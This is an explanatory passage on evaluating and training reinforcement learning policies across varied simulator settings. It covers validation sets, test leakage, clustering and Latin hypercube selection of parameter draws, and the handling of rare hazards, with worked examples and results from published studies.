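A regular mesh involves no random draws. *RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), divides each parameter's range into equal steps and tests every combination. Everyone who uses the default mesh tests the same settings, and a mesh samples the corners of the box systematically. The number of settings rises steeply with the number of parameters, from 1,000 for three parameters to 100 million for eight if each takes ten values. The suite's meshes vary at most three physical parameters. They give both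 an average and a lowest return, but could miss a narrow region of failure between mesh points.

The mesh covers the same parameter ranges from which the suite's domain randomisation draws its training settings, so it tests interpolation for a randomised policy. It can be much harder for a policy trained at the nominal setting. In the suite's hopper task, for example, the nominal torso mass is 3.53 but the range stops at 3.0, so the mesh never includes the torso mass the nominal policy trained on.

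Some recent papers define the division explicitly. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) specifies one distribution for training and another for evaluation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses three sets that share no settings, one for training, one for interpolation tests and one for extrapolation tests. A designer who also has to choose between candidate policies needs a separate validation set.

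### An early comparison of interpolation and extrapolation

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried out an early systematic comparison. They used six simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a pendulum upright, and walking with a half-cheetah or a hopper. Two or three physical parameters varied in each task, and each task had three versions:

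- In the deterministic version, every parameter stays at its nominal value.
- In the random version, each parameter comes from an interval around its nominal value.
- In the extreme version, each parameter comes from one of two intervals on either side of the random one.

For the half-cheetah, motor power was 0.9 in the deterministic version, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version. In the extreme version, every parameter lies outside its random range, so the tests don't include settings where only one is unusual. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the deterministic version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

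They trained on each version and tested on all three. Instead of returns they recorded success rates, such as how often the half-cheetah walked 20 metres, because a heavier body can change the reward without changing the goal. Three scores summarise the results:

- *Default* is the success rate after training and testing on the deterministic version.
- *Interpolation* is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
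- *Extrapolation* is the geometric mean of three success rates: deterministic training tested on the random version, deterministic training tested on the extreme version, and random training tested on the extreme version.

The study compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two additions meant to improve generalisation. After a warm-up, EPOpt trains only on the worst tenth of episodes. RL² uses a network whose memory carries over between two episodes at the same setting, so the policy can learn about the setting from the first episode. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was tested on 1,000. The table gives percentage success rates averaged over the six tasks, with standard deviations over five runs.

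| Algorithm | Memory | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | no | 78 ± 6 | 77 ± 1 | 64 ± 2 |
| A2C | yes | 81 ± 3 | 72 ± 3 | 61 ± 3 |
| PPO | no | 78 ± 2 | 71 ± 7 | 48 ± 3 |
| PPO | yes | 27 ± 10 | 41 ± 7 | 22 ± 10 |
| EPOpt with A2C | no | 2 ± 3 | 8 ± 1 | 2 ± 2 |
| EPOpt with A2C | yes | 10 ± 1 | 21 ± 1 | 5 ± 0 |
| EPOpt with PPO | no | 85 ± 8 | 85 ± 7 | 59 ± 6 |
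| EPOpt with PPO | yes | 6 ± 6 | 15 ± 4 | 10 ± 7 |
| RL² with A2C | yes | 46 ± 7 | 46 ± 5 | 34 ± 5 |
| RL² with PPO | yes | 22 ± 4 | 30 ± 9 | 21 ± 4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and that training on varied settings was enough for fairly good interpolation. The table supports this for RL² and for EPOpt with A2C, which often failed to learn even the deterministic version. But EPOpt with PPO and no memory had the best interpolation score, and its extrapolation score was 11 points higher than plain PPO's. The gains came from the three tasks with continuous actions. On the hopper, for example, EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score from 40% to 81%.

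The extrapolation score is hard to interpret. Only one of its three parts, training on the random version and testing on the extreme one, tests a randomised policy outside its training range. The score is also a geometric mean, which is zero if any part is zero, so an algorithm that learns nothing at the nominal setting scores zero however well its randomised policy does. This probably explains why PPO without memory scored 32% for interpolation on the upright pendulum and 0% for extrapolation.

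Extreme settings can also be easier than ordinary ones. On the hill-climbing task, A2C without memory scored 80% by default, 84% for interpolation and 90% for extrapolation. Packer and colleagues mapped the rewards and found that much of the extreme version gave the car a strong push, so it reached the top quickly. Anyone running an extrapolation test should therefore check how difficult its settings are, for instance by training a specialist on some of them.

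Later work supports part of the conclusion about plain methods. Zouitine and colleagues compared ordinary domain randomisation with M2TD3, which trains a policy against an adversary that chooses the parameters. Randomisation had the higher average return on all five tasks, while M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on four. For the four-legged ant, randomisation had an average return of 7,501, compared with 5,577 for M2TD3, but a worst-case return of 20, compared with 2,323. On the other three tasks where M2TD3 led in the worst case, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. Packer and colleagues averaged success over settings, so their scores could not reveal a worst-case advantage.

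The poor results for memory seem to reflect a training problem more than a flaw in the idea. Zhou and colleagues also found that a recurrent policy did no better than a memoryless one on the hopper, with returns of 917 ± 180 and 1,025 ± 49 respectively. But their own method, which probes the environment for ten steps and then resets the robot before starting the task, reached 1,303 ± 173. Without the reset, the return fell to 1,193 ± 304. Peng and colleagues' real robot arm had also done better with memory than without it.

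Training on varied settings does not always help. Zhao and colleagues used PPO to train a two-legged walker with varied mass, wind, friction and gravity. On new settings with the same spread, its return was 2,985 ± 486, compared with 3,229 ± 409 for a policy trained only at the nominal setting. Averaged over their five tasks, however, varied training improved robustness.

### The validation set

Training usually produces many candidate policies, because designers save checkpoints at different times and try different learning rates or randomisation ranges. Training return is a poor guide to choosing among them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the walker at the nominal setting, training and test scores rose together at first, but the test score fell as training continued. They also compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks under four kinds of disturbance. Variants with higher training returns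 tended to be less robust in 18 of the 20 cases, although with only seven variants per case, just three of these correlations are individually significant at the 5% level.

The designer therefore needs to compare the candidates on new settings. If these are the test settings, the winner's test score will be biased upwards, as training returns are. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and each crashes on 10% of settings, independently of the others. On 50 test settings, a typical checkpoint crashes five times, but the luckiest of the twenty crashes only 1.5 times on average. The designer would pick that checkpoint and report a crash rate of about 3%, although its expected crash rate on fresh settings is still 10%.

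This is called leakage, because information from the test reaches the policy through the designer's choices. It can be less obvious than picking a checkpoint. If the docking robot crashes in a test at a friction of 0.2, the designer might extend the training range to 0.15 and repeat the test. The robot may well have improved, but the test no longer measures how it handles conditions the designer overlooked. Packer and colleagues chose each algorithm's hyperparameters (settings of the training procedure, such as the learning rate) by success on the version used for training, so they used the interpolation score both to tune the policies and to evaluate them. With 1,000 test episodes the bias is probably modest, but it may account for some of the drop from interpolation to extrapolation.

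The designer can prevent this by using a *validation set*, a group of settings reserved for comparing candidates. These settings influence the final policy, so they are not strictly held out. They should pose the same kind of challenge as the test. If the test goes beyond the training range, validating inside that range may favour the wrong policy. One solution is to train on frictions from 0.4 to 0.8, validate on 0.3 to 0.4, and test on 0.2 to 0.3.

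A full procedure might look like this:

1. Write down the test range, how to judge whether a setting is solvable, and the score that will decide between candidates.
2. Generate the test settings with one random seed and the validation settings with another. Save the parameter vectors themselves, because a software update can change what a seed produces.
3. Generate the training settings with a third seed, and reject any that fall inside a withheld region or too close to a validation or test setting.
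4. Train each candidate several times with different training seeds. If the training set is small, redraw it for some of these runs, because the result may depend on which settings it contains.
5. Compare all candidates on the same validation settings, with the same starting states and the same seeds for sensor noise. Differences in score are then less likely to come from luck.
6. Fix the policy and the scoring code, run the test once, and report every result.

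If the designer changes the policy after seeing the test results, the old test set becomes a validation set and the new policy must be tested on new settings. When the settings are independent draws, the designer can easily draw more with a new random seed. A withheld region of the parameter space is harder to replace, because the designer now knows how policies fail there.

### How many training settings are enough

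The number of settings matters when each one takes work to build or calibrate, or when the designer wants to measure how well a policy generalises from limited experience. If the program draws a new setting for every episode, the designer does not need to fix the number in advance.

In *Dual Policy Iteration*, Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018) created only ten settings each for pole balancing and a helicopter manoeuvre, training on seven and testing on three. A policy trained on a single setting stopped improving on the test settings, which they attribute to overfitting. With only three test settings, one unusually hard setting can strongly affect the average. Repeating the experiment with several of the 120 possible splits would show how much the results depend on which settings are used for testing.

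Video games with generated levels allow much larger experiments. In *Rogue-Gym* (2019), a dungeon game, a standard agent's score on new dungeons gradually fell as it trained on 10 or 20 dungeons, but held steady when it trained on 40. Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100 to 16,000 levels, using the same number of steps each time. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The best agents played a new level in every episode, about two million levels in all.

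Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Because such runs require a lot of computation, they recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, near the point where agents begin to generalise. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the gap approached zero at around 1,000 levels in its own environments.

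In many Procgen games, adding training levels beyond a certain point raised the score on the training levels as well as on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger set works as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. Because both scores can rise while the gap between them stays the same, the score on new levels is more useful to track than the gap.

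The order of the settings also matters. In another Procgen experiment, every episode began at the same first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. They became competent on the first few, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. A training set of a thousand settings is similarly of little use if training rarely gets beyond the first twenty.

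These numbers do not apply directly to masses and frictions. Two game levels can differ in the position of every obstacle, but mass and friction affect the docking robot's braking only through its maximum deceleration, so a dozen well-spaced settings might be enough. A task with many interacting parameters, such as inserting a gear, could need far more.

A designer can find out whether the training set is large enough by training on, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 settings and plotting the validation return. If the curve is still rising at 80, more settings would probably help. If it is flat, the designer should check that training was long enough, because larger sets usually need more training, as *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) points out. The result also depends on the network. In CoinRun, a deeper network did better on new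 levels at every training set size. If the budget runs out while the curve is still rising, the choice of settings matters more, and clustering is one way to choose them.

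## Selecting parameter vectors by clustering

A program can draw thousands of parameter vectors in a second, but using one of them can take hours if the designer has to rebuild a test rig, run a slow simulator or train a specialist policy to see what return is possible. The designer then has to choose a few settings to represent all the draws, and a poor choice can be badly misleading. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one learned traffic-light controller had a normalised delay of 0.84 at the single intersection used to represent the task. When they trained and tested the same method separately on 164 intersections in Salt Lake City, its weighted average was 1.7, worse than an untuned timer.

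Choosing a few settings at random is simple but unreliable. If one kind of setting makes up 10% of the sampled settings, a random choice of ten will miss it 35% of the time. Clustering groups similar settings together, and the designer keeps one from each group.

When test episodes take little compute, there is little reason to cluster the test settings. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored policies for a two-legged walker on 1,000 randomly drawn terrains, and *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) used 500 random environments. *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy* (Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel, 2021) trained a dosing policy on one nominal patient and tested it on 200 virtual patients with perturbed parameters.

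There seems to be no standard protocol for clustering parameter draws into training and test sets. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have published separately, mostly for other purposes.

### The procedure

1. Draw a large number of settings, say 5,000, from the uncertainty distribution.
2. Rescale the parameters so that a distance of 0.1 means a comparable change in each. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation is common.
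3. Run a clustering algorithm with several different numbers of clusters, and choose one of the results.
4. Keep one real setting from each cluster as its representative.
5. Record each cluster's share of the draws.

The usual algorithm is k-means. Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the rescaled settings. For a chosen number of clusters $K$, k-means looks for centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ that minimise the sum of squared distances from each setting to its nearest centre:

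$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{k}\;\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

The program starts with $K$ guessed centres, assigns every setting to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its settings, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It can get stuck in a poor grouping, so the designer should run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest sum of squared distances between settings and their centres.

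A k-means centre is an average and may describe an environment that cannot exist. If a cluster contained equal numbers of the docking robot's two versions (10 kg with 40 newtons of braking, and 20 kg with 80), its centre would be a 15 kg robot with 60 newtons. Jayawardana and colleagues therefore replaced each centre with the nearest actual setting. The k-medoids algorithm makes this replacement unnecessary, because it chooses its centres, called medoids, from the draws themselves:

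$$\min_{m_1,\dots,m_K\in\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{k}\;d(z_i,m_k).$$

Here $d$ can be any measure of distance. Falugi, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust co-design framework for buildings operated by predictive control* that k-medoids is also less sensitive to outliers. This can also be a drawback in a robustness test, because an outlier may be the only setting where the robot crashes.

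The budget often fixes the number of clusters. When it doesn't, a common guide is the silhouette coefficient. For each setting, let $a$ be its average distance to the other settings in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and an average close to 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. Gao, Wan and colleagues, in *Contextual Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Value-based Clustering*, choose the number with the highest coefficient. Falugi and colleagues instead add clusters until every setting lies within a chosen distance of its representative. Their rule suits robustness tests better because it limits how poorly any single setting can be represented.

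Draws from a uniform distribution have no natural groups, so clustering only divides the range into compact regions. The number of clusters is the number of settings the designer has the resources to use.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer has eight draws for a small robot:

| Setting | Mass (kg) | Friction | Rescaled mass | Rescaled friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
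| B | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| E | 3.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| H | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The last two columns rescale the values to run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). On these rescaled values, the best division into three clusters is ABC (light robots on slippery floors), DEF (heavy robots with good grip) and GH (light robots with good grip). The sum of squared distances is 2.73 with one cluster, 0.97 with two, 0.09 with three and 0.04 with four. It falls little after three, so three is a natural choice.

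C and D each lie exactly at the centre of their own cluster. G and H are equally far from the centre of their shared cluster, so the designer can pick either. If they pick H, the representatives are C, D and H, with shares of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8.

If the program records mass in grams and the designer forgets to rescale, masses differ by up to 2,200 and frictions by at most 0.7, so friction has almost no effect on the distances. The sensible grouping has a sum of squares of about 120,000. Merging ABC with GH and separating either E or F from the rest of DEF (the two options tie) lowers this to about 60,000, so the new partition is better by the k-means criterion. C then represents five of the eight draws, including both light robots with good grip, even though its own floor is slippery.

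With mass in kilograms, k-means happens to find the sensible grouping even without rescaling, with a sum of 0.15 against 0.51, but this result depends on the choice of unit.

### Weighting the representatives

Clusters can differ greatly in size. Suppose three clusters contain 80%, 15% and 5% of the draws, and a policy's returns on their representatives are 500, 300 and 100. The weighted average is

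$$0.80\times500+0.15\times300+0.05\times100=450,$$

while the unweighted average is 300. The first figure estimates the average return over the uncertainty distribution. The second would be right if the three kinds of setting were equally common. Neither reveals that the policy earns only 100 in one kind of setting, so the designer should report the separate returns as well.

The shares are the right weights only if the draws came from the uncertainty distribution $p$. If a designer draws from a wider distribution $\tilde p$ to get more unusual settings, each draw should count in proportion to $p(\xi)/\tilde p(\xi)$.

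Weights can also change which training method looks best. Jayawardana and colleagues gave five random sets of weights to the same 576 cart-pole settings. PPO ranked first among four algorithms under one set and last under another.

How close the weighted average comes to the truth depends on how smoothly the return varies. Suppose that moving a distance $d$ in the rescaled parameters changes a policy's return $J$ by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. Write $w_k$ for the share of cluster $k$ and $m_{k(i)}$ for the representative of draw $i$. Then

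$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(z_i)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_kJ(m_k)\right|\;\le\;\frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d(z_i,m_{k(i)}).$$

The sum on the right is the k-medoids objective, so choosing the representatives by k-medoids minimises this bound. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It divides each parameter's range into intervals so short that performance hardly changes within them, and uses one environment to represent each combination of intervals.

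Smoothness fails where a small change in a parameter turns a success into a crash. If the docking robot's friction is uniform between 0 and 0.8, four clusters have representatives at about 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each with a quarter of the weight. Of these four, the late-braking policy crashes only at 0.1, so the estimated crash rate is 25%. The true rate is about 32%, because the robot also crashes at frictions from 0.2 to 0.25, which are in the cluster represented by 0.3.

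Testing on a randomly chosen member of each cluster, with the same weights, removes this bias. The estimated crash rate then averages 32%, though a single test gives either 25% or 50%. Using central representatives avoids this variation but introduces a bias of unknown size.

Jayawardana and colleagues provide the closest test of weighted representatives. They had trained a policy on every one of their 164 intersections, so they knew the true average and could check how well smaller selections reproduced it. K-means representatives generally came closer than random selections and varied less. They were reasonably accurate with half the intersections, but going from 164 to 82 is a modest reduction compared with using ten settings to represent thousands. On pendulum, cart-pole and half-cheetah tasks, random selection without repeats was about as accurate as k-means on average, though more variable.

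They also changed the weights to make intersections with long waits more or less common. When such intersections were common, k-means could be quite inaccurate with a small budget. They recommend random sampling with replacement when many parameters vary, because k-means works poorly on high-dimensional data. They wanted to rank training algorithms and used a separate policy for each setting, so their results are only indirect evidence for using weighted representatives to test a single randomised policy.

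### What makes two settings similar

Clustering by parameters needs no simulation, but rescaling the parameters to the same range gives each one equal importance whether or not it affects the task. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters that affect the reward through $0.01c_1+c_2$, so $c_1$ hardly matters. The four settings $(-5,4)$, $(-5,5)$, $(5,4)$ and $(5,5)$ should be paired by $c_2$, but k-means pairs them by $c_1$, which varies more. Rescaling only makes the two groupings tie. To get the right pairs, the designer has to know that $c_1$ matters a hundred times less than $c_2$, for instance from a sensitivity check.

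A formula sometimes gives a better measure for clustering. For the docking robot, the designer can calculate the maximum deceleration at each setting and cluster by that. A wet floor and a 10 kg load on a dry floor both limit the robot to about 2 m/s², so these two settings belong in the same cluster despite their different parameters.

Without a formula, the designer can run the same sequence of actions at every setting and cluster the resulting trajectories. This can detect interactions between parameters, but only if the actions reveal them. If the docking robot brakes gently, its trajectories on wet and dry floors look identical, so the sequence has to include hard braking. Chu and Wang (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering*, train a separate exploration policy to find informative actions. A recurrent network infers a task's cluster from the policy's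 trajectory, and the policy earns reward for reducing uncertainty about that cluster. They use the clusters to help a policy adapt to a new task, not to select test settings.

Returns are closer to what a robustness test measures, but they depend on the policy. The late-braking policy earns −60 on a dry floor and about −160 on a wet one, so clustering by its returns separates the two floors. The cautious policy earns −65 on both, so clustering by its returns cannot separate them. A single return also does not show why a policy failed. Crashes caused by a wet floor and by a faulty position sensor can have the same return but need different fixes.

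Falugi and colleagues faced a similar problem in choosing solar panel and battery sizes for a house. They split long records of weather and electricity prices into short periods and found the cheapest design for each. They then clustered the periods by cost and design, because volatile prices made cost alone an unreliable guide. This cut computing time at least tenfold, and performance was only 0.6% worse than with the full problem. The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be to train a specialist for each setting and compare the specialists' returns and behaviour, but this usually takes too much computation.

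Gao and colleagues use a cheaper source of information, the value network. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train such a network alongside the policy to predict the return from each state. They first train one policy on all settings and give its value network the form

$$V(s,c)=\phi_s(s)^{\top}\phi_c(c),$$

where $s$ is the state, $c$ is the setting, and $\phi_s$ and $\phi_c$ are lists of numbers that the network computes from them. If two settings have similar lists $\phi_c(c)$, the network predicts similar returns for them from every state. The program runs k-means on these lists, trains a new policy for each cluster, and divides a cluster further if its silhouette coefficient is too low.

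They compared this with training a single policy and with clustering the original parameters. In the first three tasks below, the setting included irrelevant numbers. In the next three, the relevant physical parameter was the difference between two listed numbers. The last task is simulated stock trading with varying transaction fees.

| Task | One policy | Clusters from parameters | Clusters from value network |
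|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, irrelevant number added | −841 | −818 | −781 |
| Cart-pole, irrelevant numbers added | 92.1 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| Acrobot, irrelevant numbers added | −99.3 | −77.0 | −71.1 |
| Pendulum, difference matters | −1,638 | −1,641 | −1,539 |
| Cart-pole, difference matters | 93.9 | 95.2 | 110.0 |
| Acrobot, difference matters | −200 | −200 | −171 |
| Stock trading, trained with PPO | 121 | 303 | 461 |

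Value-based clusters have the highest average return throughout, though on the second cart-pole task their lead over parameter clusters is only about 1.6 standard errors. The first pendulum result probably depends heavily on the parameters' scales. The irrelevant parameter averaged 10 in half the settings and 400 in the other half, while gravity averaged 10 or 50, so k-means grouped the settings by the irrelevant parameter. If both had been rescaled to the same spread, grouping by gravity would have given a lower sum of squares. The tasks where the difference between two parameters matters are stronger evidence, because rescaling each parameter separately cannot reveal that difference.

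All these scores come from a set of policies, and the setting's cluster determines which one acts. A robot that cannot measure friction could not choose among them. The method also needs an extra round of training, and the quality of the first policy's value network limits the quality of the clusters. A designer who wants clusters only for selecting settings could stop after the k-means step, but Gao and colleagues did not test that use.

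### Training on cluster centres

If clustering finds representative settings, training on them should produce policies that work well on the rest. Two related studies tested this with several policies, each trained at one setting. For every target setting they then used whichever trained policy did best there. Let $\pi_x$ be the policy trained at setting $x$ and $J(\pi_x,y)$ its return at setting $y$. The program adds training settings one at a time, choosing the $k$th as

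$$x_k=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{x'\in\{x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},x\}}J(\pi_{x'},y)\Big].$$

$J(\pi_x,y)$ is unknown until the program has trained $\pi_x$. MBTL, from *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024), predicts it in two parts. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, predicts how well training will go at each candidate setting. The predicted return then falls linearly as the target moves away from the training setting. The program favours candidates with a large predicted improvement or a very uncertain outcome.

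Only one parameter varied in each task. With 15 trained policies, MBTL's average normalised score was 0.767 on ten traffic tasks and 0.900 on twelve control tasks. Choosing the training settings at random gave 0.759 and 0.890. Choosing them with all the results known in advance gave 0.785 and 0.930, so MBTL closed only about a quarter of the gap between random and fully informed selection.

Its successor adds a clustering method. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, show when selecting training settings is exactly a clustering problem. Suppose that

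$$J(\pi_x,y)=J(\pi_y,y)-\mathrm{dist}(x,y).$$

In words, a policy from elsewhere does as well as the target's own specialist, minus a penalty for the distance between the two settings. The average that the program wants to maximise then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[J(\pi_y,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\min_{x'}\mathrm{dist}(x',y)\Big].$$

The first term does not depend on which settings the program chooses, so maximising the whole expression means minimising the average distance to the nearest training setting, which is what clustering does. The method adds the centres one at a time, keeps earlier ones fixed and measures distance by adding up the differences in each parameter.

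The distance between two settings is the same in both directions, but the loss from moving a policy between them often isn't. A docking policy trained on a wet floor loses five points on a dry floor, where it scores −65 instead of −60. A policy trained on a dry floor loses about 95 points on a wet one. If a tenth of floors are wet and the designer can train on only one floor, the wet floor is the better choice, even though clustering would pick a dry one.

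After each round, the full method of Zhou, Cho and Wu checks for such problems by testing whether training works about equally well everywhere, and whether returns change in the same direction on both sides of a training setting for most parameters. If either check fails, it uses MBTL's Gaussian process to choose the next training setting. The table shows normalised scores when three parameters vary.

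| Benchmark | Policies trained / settings | One policy for all | Random choice | Clustering | Gaussian process | Switching method | Fully informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 12 / 900 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Two-legged walker | 12 / 512 | 0.568 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Driving at intersections | 50 / 216 | 0.379 | 0.529 | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.631 |
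| Crop management | 50 / 216 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.221 |

Clustering clearly helped on the walker task but did worse than random choice on the intersection task, where its assumptions fail. On the other two tasks, random choice was close to the best possible. Even on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, random choice scored 0.701, clustering 0.704 and the fully informed choice 0.705. Cluster centres can therefore be good training settings, but their advantage over random ones is often small.

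Zhou, Cho and Wu scored the policies on the same grid of settings from which they chose the training settings, so the results are not held-out. The results also give no direct evidence about training a single policy on all the centres together, because the single policy in the table was trained on every setting and received the parameters as input.

### Dividing clusters between training and testing

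After clustering the settings, the designer can divide them into training and test sets in two ways, to test different things. Taking training and test settings from every cluster tests coverage, which is whether the policy handles new examples of every kind of setting it trained on. In the worked example, the designer could train on A, B, D, E and G and test on C, F and H. Every test setting is then within 0.17 of a training setting in rescaled units.

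Withholding a whole cluster tests transfer to a new kind of setting. If the designer trains on ABC and DEF and tests on GH, each test setting is at least 0.71 from the nearest training setting. GH combines light robots with good floor grip, which training includes separately but never together. Withholding DEF instead would test extrapolation, because training would cover masses of 1.0 to 1.2 kg and testing would cover 2.8 to 3.2 kg. The designer should therefore report where the withheld cluster lies.

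A good result on cluster GH is weak evidence of how well the policy would do on cluster DEF. To test performance on every cluster, the designer can withhold each one in turn and train a new policy on the rest. These results evaluate the training method rather than a final policy trained on all the clusters, because no new kind of setting would be left to test that policy on.

Neighbouring clusters can touch, so the designer should also discard training settings that lie very close to the withheld cluster.

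Clustering all the sampled parameter vectors before splitting them into training and test sets does not leak test results, as long as the clustering uses only the parameters. Clustering by returns or by a value network can leak test results if the underlying policy was trained on the test settings. The designer can avoid this by training that policy only on the training settings and then assigning each test setting to the nearest cluster.

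No published work seems to have tested either division on clustered parameter draws. The closest precedents are regions that researchers withheld by hand, such as the five wind directions of Raileanu and colleagues. Fresh random draws are preferable for the final score when practical, because confidence bounds for independent draws do not apply to settings that an algorithm selected for their position.

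### Rare and dangerous settings

A group of settings gets its own cluster only if separating it reduces the total distance enough, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose the designer of the docking robot draws 1,000 floors, of which 980 are dry, with frictions spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and 20 are wet, with a friction of 0.2. With three clusters, k-means groups the wet floors with the dry floors up to about 0.51. That cluster's representative has a friction of about 0.44, at which the late-braking robot stops normally.

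The policy earns −60 on all three representatives, so its estimated average is −60. This is close to the true average of −62, but the test misses every crash. With a fourth cluster, k-means would group the wet floors separately. The designer would not know to add one, because nothing in the test results indicates a problem.

Even without rare groups, representatives tend to lie in the middle of their clusters, so the test misses the edges of the range. A larger pool of draws does not change this, but it is still worth having, because a pool of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing a kind of setting with a probability of one in a thousand.

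Known hazards should go into the test whether or not clustering selects them. The designer can give each hazard its own cluster and its true weight, which keeps the average correct. Falugi and colleagues also validate their design on data not used to create it. If the design does badly in some period, they add that period to the representatives and repeat the optimisation. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to run test episodes, which take little compute, on many validation settings and add the settings where the policy fails to the training set.

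Choosing only the hardest settings can make the training settings too similar to one another. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study methods that predict the difficulty of many candidate settings and train on the hardest. They prove that if difficulty varies continuously and has a single peak, the selected settings cluster around that peak as the number of candidates grows. This happened with an earlier method, MPTS, on a walking task when it had eight candidates for every setting it selected.

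Their own method, PDTS, adds a reward for variety. In each round it draws 64 candidates for every setting it needs. A model trained on earlier results predicts the policy's loss $\hat\ell_i$ at each candidate $z_i$, and the program looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\hat\ell_i+\gamma\sum_{i,j\in S}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how much variety counts relative to difficulty. Finding the best set exactly is computationally hard, so PDTS uses an approximate search. It scores the candidates with the model's predictions instead of running extra episodes.

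Qu and colleagues compared PDTS with ordinary domain randomisation on three simulated robotics and game tasks, over seven training runs. PDTS raised the average return over the worst tenth of settings by more than 8% on every task, and by 73% on a lunar landing game. On an object-pushing task, it reached ordinary randomisation's best average return 2.4 times faster. Its landing policy also performed better than policies trained with the other methods at engine strengths outside the training range.

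Clustering tends to select settings near the middle of each group, whereas the variety term in PDTS favours settings that are far apart, which pushes the selection towards the edges. The selected settings also change as the policy improves, and they have no weights relating them to the uncertainty distribution. PDTS is therefore a way of choosing training settings, and the average return on its selection would not estimate the average over all settings.

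### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a few settings over the range without first drawing thousands. To choose $n$ settings, the program cuts each parameter's distribution into $n$ slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values of different parameters at random. With ten settings, each tenth of the mass distribution and each tenth of the friction distribution is sampled exactly once. Ten independent draws would leave, on average, 3.5 of each parameter's ten slices empty.

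If the parameters are independent, each setting on its own follows the uncertainty distribution, so a plain average over the settings is an unbiased estimate of the average return and needs no cluster weights. The parameters' units also don't need rescaling, because the slices depend only on probability.

The method balances each parameter separately but not their combinations. With four masses and four frictions, about one random pairing in twelve makes friction either rise steadily with mass or fall steadily as mass rises. Designers can generate many samples and keep the one whose closest two settings are furthest apart, but measuring that distance requires rescaling the parameters.

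Dependence between parameters is harder to handle with Latin hypercube sampling. For the two versions of the docking robot, the basic method would combine the heavy body with the weak motors, although neither version has both. Clustering keeps the real combinations because every representative is one of the sampled parameter vectors. It can also use distances based on behaviour, which Latin hypercube sampling cannot.

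Neither method reliably finds rare hazards when it selects only a few settings. If 2% of floors are wet, a Latin hypercube sample of ten settings includes a wet floor only 20% of the time, because wet floors fill a fifth of the lowest friction slice. With 50 settings, wet floors fill the lowest slice completely, so the sample always includes exactly one.

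## Training one policy across many settings

After choosing the settings, the designer trains the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the simulator's parameters change between episodes. The designer still has to decide how often to draw new settings, what information about them the policy receives, and how much weight to give its worst episodes.

### The training loop

The basic version repeats five steps:

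1. Draw a batch of settings from the training distribution, and reject any that belong to the validation or test regions.
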